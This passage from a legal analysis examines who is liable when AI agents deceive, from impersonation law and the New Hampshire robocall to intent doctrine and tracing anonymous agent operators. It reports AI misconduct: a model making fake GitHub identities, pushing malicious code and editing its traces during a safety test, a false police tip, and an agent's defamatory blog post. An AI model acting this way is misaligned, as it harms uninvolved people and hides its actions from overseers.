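Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says the agency will enforce existing law after a period of what it calls "overactive rulemaking", and does not mention individuals. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the Impersonation Rule among its current rulemakings without saying what might change. On 24 September, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on a different extension of the rule, to online platforms that help spread impersonation scams. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks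 Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the agency is concerned about how platforms optimise advertising, but did not propose specific wording.

The FTC has also retreated from using section 5 against toolmakers. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed customer reviews that users might post as genuine, but it set the order aside in December 2025. Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* suggests that the reversal may significantly limit when the agency can hold a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent therefore faces less risk of FTC action than it did in 2024, at least when the customer is the one who decides to deceive.

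### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. State investigators estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000.

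Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. Wire fraud was a poor fit because the call did not ask anyone for money. The FTC's rule was not yet in force, and it covers only commerce. The case then tested almost every other available law.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within three weeks, ruling on 8 February that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires a person's consent before their mobile phone is called with an artificial or prerecorded voice, though noncommercial calls to home landlines have a limited exemption. FCC rules also require callers to state at the start of such a message who is responsible for the call.

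An artificial voice does not have to be a recording, so this ruling should cover an AI agent that composes its replies during the call. California's older rule on prerecorded messages may not cover such an agent. The requirement to say who is responsible also addresses the deception of hiding whom an agent acts for, which few bot laws cover. But the ruling did not require callers to say that the voice is artificial. And in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private suits under the Act do not have to follow the FCC's reading of it.

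The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, which forbids displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and made it final in September. It had a simpler case against Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network. Lingo had given the calls the highest level of assurance that the caller was entitled to use the number, without checking properly. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, then settled in August for $1 million and a commitment from Lingo to check its customers more strictly.

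New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the trial was about what the statutes meant and what he had intended.

Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll with no real vote to suppress, because the national party had refused to recognise it. He also said that the message never named Biden and that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count before it. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded this one, but the result shows how much a defendant can gain by disputing a legal element such as "candidate", even when nobody disputes who arranged the deception.

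The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation, a company involved in sending the calls, in March 2024. They sued under the federal ban on intimidating voters and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The telephone law lets a recipient claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, without proving that the voice fooled them. The suit was still pending when the jury acquitted Kramer fifteen months later.

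| Proceeding | Main allegation | Result | Money | Time since the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Vouching for a caller ID without proper checks | Settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million | 7 months |
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID with harmful intent | Fine, September 2024 | $6 million, which Kramer said he would not pay | 8 months |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal, June 2025 | None | Nearly 17 months |
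| Voters' civil suit | Voter intimidation and unlawful calls | Continuing in June 2025 | None awarded by then | Filed after 8 weeks |

By the time of the acquittal, only the carrier, Lingo, had agreed to pay anything, although it had neither written nor recorded the message. The FCC had to show only that Lingo had failed in a technical duty, not what it thought of the call. Kramer owed six times as much, but he told the Associated Press after the trial that he wouldn't pay. The government would have to sue to collect.

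All this happened in a case where investigators identified the caller within weeks and he confessed. The primary took place two days after the calls, so the deception was over before anyone could act.

### State attorneys general and federal priorities in 2026

States continue to use general consumer law against AI companies. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that one clear enforcement priority is AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals. Its leading example is Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies over Emilie, a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist.

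That company has since entered bankruptcy. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed a notice in the proceedings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, though the filing is mainly about privacy and children's safety. The states worry that a buyer could reverse the protections the company adopted voluntarily. Bankruptcy does not usually stop a state from seeking an order against unlawful conduct, so Pennsylvania's case can probably continue. However, any state that won a penalty would have to compete with other creditors to collect it.

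The President's instructions to federal prosecutors about AI have little to do with lies about identity. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to further another crime during such a break-in. It names the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and gives the example of using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. It does not mention impersonation or disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order creates no new criminal liability.

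This priority would cover an agent that talks an employee into revealing a password and then uses it to enter the company's system, but not one that talks the employee into making a bank transfer, because the second agent never enters a computer unlawfully. The boundary is unsettled for agents that log in with their user's permission. Baker McKenzie reports that the district court in the marketplace lawsuit over disguised browsing has, for now, rejected the argument that an agent automatically inherits its user's right to enter a site.

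The fraudulent bank transfer fits better under an earlier order, signed on 6 March 2026. According to NTD's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat Cybercrime, Predatory Schemes* (2026), the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise "cyber-enabled fraud" and targets schemes including phishing and impersonation. It focuses mainly on international criminal organisations. Under either order, a prosecutor must still prove that a person intended to defraud someone.

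## Proving intent when the agent chose the lie

Wire fraud, false personation and the BOT Act all require a guilty state of mind, and the BOT Act requires two layers of intent. When an agent composed the lie itself, a prosecutor has to connect the lie to something a person wanted, knew or ignored.

Courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so someone who never thought to check is not wilfully blind.

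A hypothetical sole trader in New York installs solar panels and uses an AI agent to email homeowners. Some of them buy because the agent falsely says it is writing for their electricity company. The emails are identical in the four versions below, which differ only in what the installer wanted and knew.

### The installer orders the lie

In the first version, the installer instructs the agent to say that it works for the electricity company. He has the same intent as if he had typed every email, even if he never reads one. Wire fraud, the FTC's Impersonation Rule and New York's offence of pretending to represent an organisation can all apply. The written instruction may make him easier to convict than an employer who gave a salesman the same order aloud.

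He might object that he told the homeowners nothing and that the software made the statements. Criminal law answers the human version of this argument with the doctrine of the innocent agent, under which someone who commits a crime through a person unaware of it is guilty as the main offender. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her own young son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the boy knew what was in the bottle.

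American versions of the doctrine differ in how well they fit software. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, covers someone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act, but an AI agent is not a person. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), fits better because it covers anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if they did it themselves. A court could also skip the doctrine and treat the agent as a tool, like an automatic dialler.

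Agents embellish the lies they are told to tell. If this one invented an employee number, that would hardly help the installer's defense, because the detail would serve the fraud he ordered. If it also posed as a police officer to frighten a homeowner, prosecutors would need to show that he intended that too in order to charge him with the more serious impersonation.

### The installer knows that the agent tends to lie

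In the second version, the installer tells the agent only to sell as many panels as it can. After a week he reads the logs and finds that the agent claims to work for the electricity company in about one conversation in a hundred. Sales are good, so he leaves it running.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A 1% chance that the agent tells the lie in one conversation is far below that standard. But over 1,000 independent conversations, the chance that it never tells the lie is about 1 in 23,000. The installer therefore knows that some homeowners will be deceived, though not which ones. His lawyer would answer that each charge concerns a particular homeowner, for whom he knew only of a small risk. It is an open question whether a court should consider the conversations singly or together, and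 the answer could decide the case for a high-volume agent.

Some offences require more than knowledge. New York defines intent as a "conscious objective", and the installer could say, perhaps truthfully, that he would have preferred honest sales. A jury could still infer intent from his reading the logs, keeping the agent running and taking the money. Wire fraud may be easier to prove, because some federal appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as intent to defraud.

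If he had received one complaint and switched off the logs to avoid finding out more, he might be wilfully blind. Wilful blindness would satisfy a requirement of knowledge, but not one of purpose. If he had noticed the complaint, recognised the risk and carried on without investigating, he would probably be reckless.

### The installer should have known

The third installer never opens the agent's logs or reads the warning in its documentation that it may misstate whom it represents. He does not want the lie, know about it or suspect it, so he lacks intent, knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness. He is only negligent, which is not enough for the fraud and false-personation offences.

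*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case of this type. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, respond to other developers and write blog posts with minimal prompts, and had not read the post before it appeared. It is much easier to argue that someone who lets an agent publish unread posts about other people should expect trouble than to argue that the operator intended this post.

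### Nobody foresaw the lie

The fourth installer took every sensible precaution. He told the agent to be truthful, tested it and read a sample of its emails every week. The agent still told a lie, of a kind nobody had reported before.

The innocent-agent doctrine fails here because it transfers only conduct. The act of the nurse or the software counts as the act of the person behind it, but that person must already have the guilty mind. If the mother in *Michael* had honestly believed that the bottle held medicine, no one would have murdered the baby. The agent's drive to make sales cannot supply the guilty mind, since the law does not recognise that drive as a state of mind and the doctrine cannot transfer a state of mind to the user. California's AB 316 stops civil defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not supply a missing intent either.

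The guilty mind can also be divided between two parties. The developer's testers may have seen the lie, while the installer, who profited from it, had not. American courts can sometimes combine what several employees of one company knew, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but no settled rule combines a customer's motive with a supplier's knowledge. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a similar example from copyright law. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's general request is not evidence that the user specifically knew of the copying or was wilfully blind to it.

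| What the installer did | State of mind | Criminal offences | Other law that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the lie | Intent | False personation, wire fraud | Deceit; refunds and penalties under the Impersonation Rule |
| Knew the agent tended to lie | Knowledge, and perhaps intent by inference | Wire fraud probably; false personation if the jury infers a purpose | Deceit; refunds and penalties under the Rule |
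| Should have known | Negligence | None of the offences above | Refunds under the Rule, and penalties if the circumstances fairly implied knowledge; negligent misrepresentation |
| Could not have foreseen it | None | None of the offences above | Refunds under the Rule; section 5 of the FTC Act; bot-disclosure laws without a mental element |

The fourth version is becoming harder to claim. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AI Security Institute, September 2026) reported that an OpenAI model created fake identities in simulated tests and attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding changes to code. A large company that deploys agents would struggle to say it had never heard of such behaviour. The installer could say so honestly, which matters because recklessness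 depends on what he was actually aware of.

Courts will also have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Yao discusses scholars who argue that AI misbehaviour is foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could predict a particular instance. Yao accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide blame between a user and a developer. It would help even less in a fraud trial, because knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is much weaker than knowing that this one will claim to work for the electricity company.

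### Misrepresentation in English law

If the installer worked in Leeds, a homeowner could sue him for misrepresentation. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that this claim requires a false statement by one party, or its agent, that induces the other to enter a contract. Young argues that the traditional principles depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous systems challenge both. An article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* reports no English authority on negligent misstatement by a chatbot and suggests such claims may be impractical to litigate.

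In its non-binding statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce tried to say what a court would decide, but only about harm that nobody caused deliberately. A court must attribute an AI agent's statement to somebody before any state of mind matters. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English case has decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person, but liability may arise when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it. An agent that a trader sends out to find customers seems to fit that description.

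Deceit, the English civil claim for fraud, is the hardest to establish. According to Enyo Law's account of the statement, the developer or user must have intended the AI to produce the false output, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must also have intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May reports a further condition, "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters". The second installer has read the logs and knows what kind of lie the agent tells and to whom, so he probably meets this condition, but the fourth installer knows neither the kind of lie nor who is told it.

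The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned contracts made by trading programs. The court considered what the programmer knew from when the program was written until the contract was made. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output and the programmer could know roughly what they would do. This approach is less useful when an agent composes a new sentence for each customer.

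For negligent misrepresentation, the Taskforce suggests examining the careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than the output itself. This approach would cover the third installer, who deployed the agent without reading its documentation. For harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, Freshfields quotes the panel's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on the system's abilities, its autonomy and how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

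The Misrepresentation Act 1967 could help the homeowner even more. Once a court attributes the false statement to the other party to the contract, that party must pay damages unless he proves that he reasonably believed it was true. A careful business might prove this for most chatbot errors, but the installer always knew that he did not work for the electricity company. On the Act's wording, even the fourth installer would struggle to use this defence, so he would have to argue that the agent's statement was not his. The homeowner might also be able to cancel the contract without proving fault.

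### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small test network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly told the model the intended route was off limits. The model turned to GitHub, a website where developers share code, and submitted malicious code to a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

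According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI model created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The offences discussed so far fit badly. False-personation laws seldom cover invented private people, and the model sought access, not money. Computer-misuse offences fit the malicious code better. But any charge that requires intent would be hard to prove, because no human appears to have wanted the deception.

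AISI's staff wanted the model to solve the challenge. They neither told it to deceive anyone nor told it not to. AISI reports that it did not expect internet access to lead the model to act against real people, which is a denial of knowledge.

Recklessness is a closer call. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. A prosecutor could add that OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, and that AISI later compared the two, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

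Still, accepting some risk from open internet access is different from accepting the risk that a model would invent people and use them to pressure a stranger. AISI's account fits negligence better. But a negligence claim would need a loss, and the investigation found none.

Anthropic had even less control over the events. It built the model, but AISI, as a trusted testing partner, switched the filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", which is a judgement about the model and does not suggest that anyone at Anthropic expected the fake accounts.

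### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In the second July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a single false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as its developer Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam.

Pennsylvania's law on false reports, 18 Pa.C.S. 4906, closely describes this conduct. A person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. A more serious version requires an intent to implicate someone. Both depend on what a person knew at the time of the report, and nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic asked for the tip or knew of it then.

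According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". In a prosecution, however, the delay would be evidence for the defence, because Anthropic could not have knowingly made a report in July that it did not discover until the autumn. A law that requires knowledge therefore treats a company with poor monitoring better than one that watches its agents closely, unless a prosecutor can show that the company avoided looking.

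Anthropic now knows that its models can do this, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. If it restored that access without new safeguards and a model did it again, recklessness would be easier to prove, though Pennsylvania's offence would still require knowledge.

### Proposed repairs and the objections to them

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) start from the premise that AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and propose relying on objective standards. A court would either ascribe an intention, for instance by assuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of an act, or measure the conduct against a standard such as reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Under a reasonable care standard, the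 third installer would be liable, and a case against AISI would depend on whether a careful tester would have left internet access open.

Civil law already works largely like this, so the proposal fits easily there, but the Constitution limits its use in American criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the state has to prove intent. A legislature could create an offence that requires only negligence, but that would expose small traders to prosecution over statements they had never seen.

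It is also unclear what reasonable care involves. After the GitHub incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. When Anthropic reviewed four other incidents, it used Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Courts might come to expect searches like these from large companies, but they are unlikely to expect them from a sole trader.

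Mukherjee and Chang would keep the intent requirement but change how to prove it. Their framework, Operational Agency, uses three features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it: how strongly it pursues a goal (a proxy for intent), how it predicts outcomes (a proxy for foresight) and its safety design (a proxy for the standard of care). A court would then place this evidence on a causal graph of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users to divide the blame among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction for looking past the AI to the choices people made, and they do not want to make the AI a legal person.

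The proxy for intent is the weakest of the three. An agent's pursuit of sales shows that the installer wanted sales, as every trader does, and a court that inferred intent to deceive from this would convict honest people. Safety design is better evidence because somebody chose it, but the reason for the choice matters too. AISI switched off the filters to find out what the model could do, and treating their absence as proof of carelessness would discourage the testing that uncovered the problem.

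A bolder idea is to treat the agent's own goals as evidence. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. California's and New York's frontier-model laws already make this comparison, referring to conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human committed it, but they use it to describe risks, not to convict anyone. A court could go further and treat an agent's recorded reasoning as evidence that the lie was deliberate and not a random error, though it would still have to link that purpose to a person.

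The reasoning itself may also be unreliable. In the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 wrote at one point that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the test, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

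A prosecutor could quote the model's direct answers as proof that it knew the truth, and the defence could quote its reasoning as proof of an honest mistake. If a human defendant claimed a convenient belief without good reasons for it, a jury could doubt that the defendant really held it. Nobody knows whether that inference is sound for a model, whose written reasoning may not reflect what caused the action.

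Yao thinks it is futile to search the user's mind or the model's internals, and would instead use the log of their interaction to find where the agent departed from its task. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log could show that he authorised the outreach and never saw the sponsorship. This approach is designed for civil claims, where a court can divide responsibility without finding a guilty mind. In a criminal case, a log is most useful for showing what the user saw. If the installer's account shows that he opened the emails about the electricity company on Monday and left the agent running until Friday, the prosecutor has good evidence of knowledge without having to interpret the agent's reasoning.

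## Tracing the agent and deciding who answers for it

A prosecutor cannot use logs showing that the solar installer read his agent's emails without connecting the agent to him. Attribution requires finding out who ran the agent and deciding whether that person, the developer or somebody else is legally responsible for what it did. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Amazon knew which company had built the shopping agent on its website, but an appeals court held that this company was probably the wrong one to accuse of breaking in. When an agent attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, the person running it was the obvious one to blame, but nobody knew who that was.

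### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, who recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library's code faster. According to Willison (2026), the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because the project wants a human involved in every contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, which accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page dates the incident to 11 February.

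The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, said it ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns language models into agents. It concealed only who it was acting for, so a law requiring it to disclose that it was a machine would not have helped Shambaugh.

For several days nobody claimed the agent, and Shambaugh had only its public activity to examine. Using a method a reader sent him, he compiled its GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have had to sleep, but it doesn't show who started the software. He also sorted the activity by time of day, which might have indicated the operator's time zone. But the agent spent much of its time answering other people, so the pattern probably reflected when Americans use GitHub.

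Shambaugh then asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with control of the account could do this, and they would not have to give their name.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and said that the agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's files. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. By this account, the operator mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words and did not order the attack.

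Outsiders cannot check most of that. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human was pretending to be one. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he gives evidence for each. For example, the agent's posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones and contained spelling mistakes, which suggests that different authors wrote them. However, the operator could have invented the whole story, and did leave the agent running for six days after the attack.

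After about a week, the public had a plausible account of how the agent ran but not its operator's name. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

The news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article containing quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. This was the second set of AI-generated falsehoods about him within days, but this time the publisher was identifiable and had a reputation to protect. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

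### Where the evidence runs out

A court could have helped Shambaugh trace the agent further. In the United States, someone can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena requiring a company such as GitHub to hand over the email and internet addresses behind an account. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, courts usually require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask anyone. Police can demand subscriber and payment records, and can get the contents of messages with a warrant.

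| Evidence | What it could show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on GitHub, email or social media | Sign-up details, phone number, internet addresses | Throwaway email addresses, and services that hide the user's location |
| Payments for models, servers or web domains | A card or bank account | Stolen cards, some cryptocurrency, free services |
| The model provider's logs | The operator's instructions and the agent's output | Several providers may each hold a fragment, and they delete old logs |
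| The hosting company's records | Who rented the server and who connected to it | A home computer has no host, and an operator can delete a virtual machine |
| The agent's own files | Its configuration, memory and standing orders | The operator or the agent can edit them, and someone must first find the machine |

The model provider's logs matter most when the dispute is over who decided to deceive. An investigator could have used them to check whether Rathbun's operator typed "attack him" or only "respond how you want", but would have had to find out which companies supplied the models and contact each one before it deleted its records. American law allows the government to make some providers preserve existing records for 90 days while it applies for a court order.

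Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home removes that source. The instructions are then only on the operator's machine, which investigators cannot search until they know whose it is. Shambaugh makes a similar point about prevention, saying that the big laboratories' safety filters don't help with open models on personal computers.

Even a self-hosted agent leaves traces, because it has to reach its victims through someone else's service. How far investigators can follow those traces depends on the operator's goal. The man in Vienna whose agent writes to landlords as Anna must eventually attend a viewing, and a fraudster must collect the money. An operator who only wants to damage a reputation or sway opinion never has to appear, so investigators can trace only the accounts and servers.

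Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner, and proposes a credit system for AI. The phrase "no owner" conflates agents whose owner is unknown with agents that nobody is in charge of. Rathbun had an owner whom nobody could identify, which is a problem for investigators. An agent that kept running on its own after its owner died or lost track of it would be a problem for the law, because even a perfect investigation might find nobody in charge. A credit record would do little about an unknown owner who can abandon a bad record and start again with a new agent.

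### The limits of vicarious liability

Once investigators have identified an agent's deployer, an employer's liability for an employee seems a natural model for the deployer's liability. But software cannot commit a tort, and even an employer is generally not liable when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose. If courts applied that limit to agents, a deployer could again use the agent's autonomy as an excuse, arguing that the agent had abandoned its assigned task when it started impersonating people.

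A business is also usually not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, because it doesn't control how the contractor works. A sole trader who rents an agent from a large developer has little control over how the model behaves, and could argue that the agent is more like a contractor than an employee. The developer would reply that it never chose the task, and both would be partly right, because each controls only part of what the agent does.

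Courts avoid these problems if they treat the agent as the deployer's instrument. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took this view in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" This reasoning works well for the installer who orders his agent to lie, but less well for the installer who told his agent to sell panels and got lies he had not asked for, because Ferguson was describing a tool that does what it is told.

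*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the easiest kind of case for the instrument approach. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

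The tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one page against another.

The Air Canada ruling decided a small claim and does not bind other courts. It also depended on facts that a deceptive agent can easily change. The chatbot was on a page with Air Canada's name on it, but an agent that writes to strangers from a new email account is not part of anyone's website, so the deceived person must first prove whose it is. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, so a deployer that had taken such care would have an argument that Air Canada lacked.

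American law has dealt with automated contracts since 2000, when Congress passed the E-SIGN Act. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act or respond without a human reviewing each step, a definition that fits AI agents well. The act bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because such a program helped make it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

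That condition does not define when an action is attributable to someone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, is slightly more specific. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a party may prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The statute also allows programs to form a contract even if no human knew of the terms.

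If these American rules governed the Davos sponsorship deal, the man whose agent agreed to it overnight could not escape it merely because he was asleep. He could still argue that the agent had gone beyond anything he set it to do, so the agreement was not his act. The organiser would answer that the man had chosen the agent, given it his name and left it running. The statutes were written for programs that followed fixed rules, such as a system that reorders stock, and do not settle whose argument is right.

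Both acts concern transactions, so they can bind a deployer to an agreement that an agent made, but they don't make anyone liable for an agent's attack on a maintainer or its false tip to the police.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped civil defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. The law mainly affects causation. When a third person deliberately chooses to do wrong, a court may find that the choice broke the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. Without AB 316, a deployer might have argued that its agent was such a third person.

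Defendants cannot argue that the agent decided to lie by itself, but they may still dispute causation and foreseeability or say that another party shares the blame. The same facts can often support both the forbidden argument and a permitted one, such as that nobody could have predicted the lie. But if the installer's documentation warned that the agent might misstate whom it worked for, the lie was predictable, and the installer cannot fall back on the agent's independence.

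If Shambaugh had sued Rathbun's operator for defamation in California, AB 316 would have ruled out the most tempting defence, that the agent acted autonomously. The dispute would then have centred on the file that set the agent's personality, which told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Shambaugh thinks such an attack was a predictable result if the operator wrote those lines, but the agent could edit the file and may have written some of them itself. None of this can begin without a defendant, and AB 316 does nothing to help identify the operator.

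### What the developer answers for

Developers are harder to hold liable than deployers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds fundamental gaps in liability for agents, above all for model developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents.

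Product liability, the usual claim against a manufacturer, is poorly suited to deception cases. It mainly compensates for injury and damage to property, and American courts generally won't let buyers use it to recover money lost on a bad bargain. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but it too is limited to harms such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A landlord who let a flat to Anna, or a homeowner who overpaid for solar panels, would have to rely on other law.

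A customer who pays damages for an agent's lie may be unable to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that customers' contracts may give them very little recourse against the supplier if an agent goes rogue.

Regulators have more room to act. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, covering safety controls and agents that operated outside their test environments. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will in practice need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would help the FTC divide blame between a developer and a deployer when it knows who both are, but an anonymous operator has a strong incentive not to keep them.

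### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over disguised browsing has produced the first federal appeals court ruling on who acts when an agent acts. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy things for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and declined to add a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

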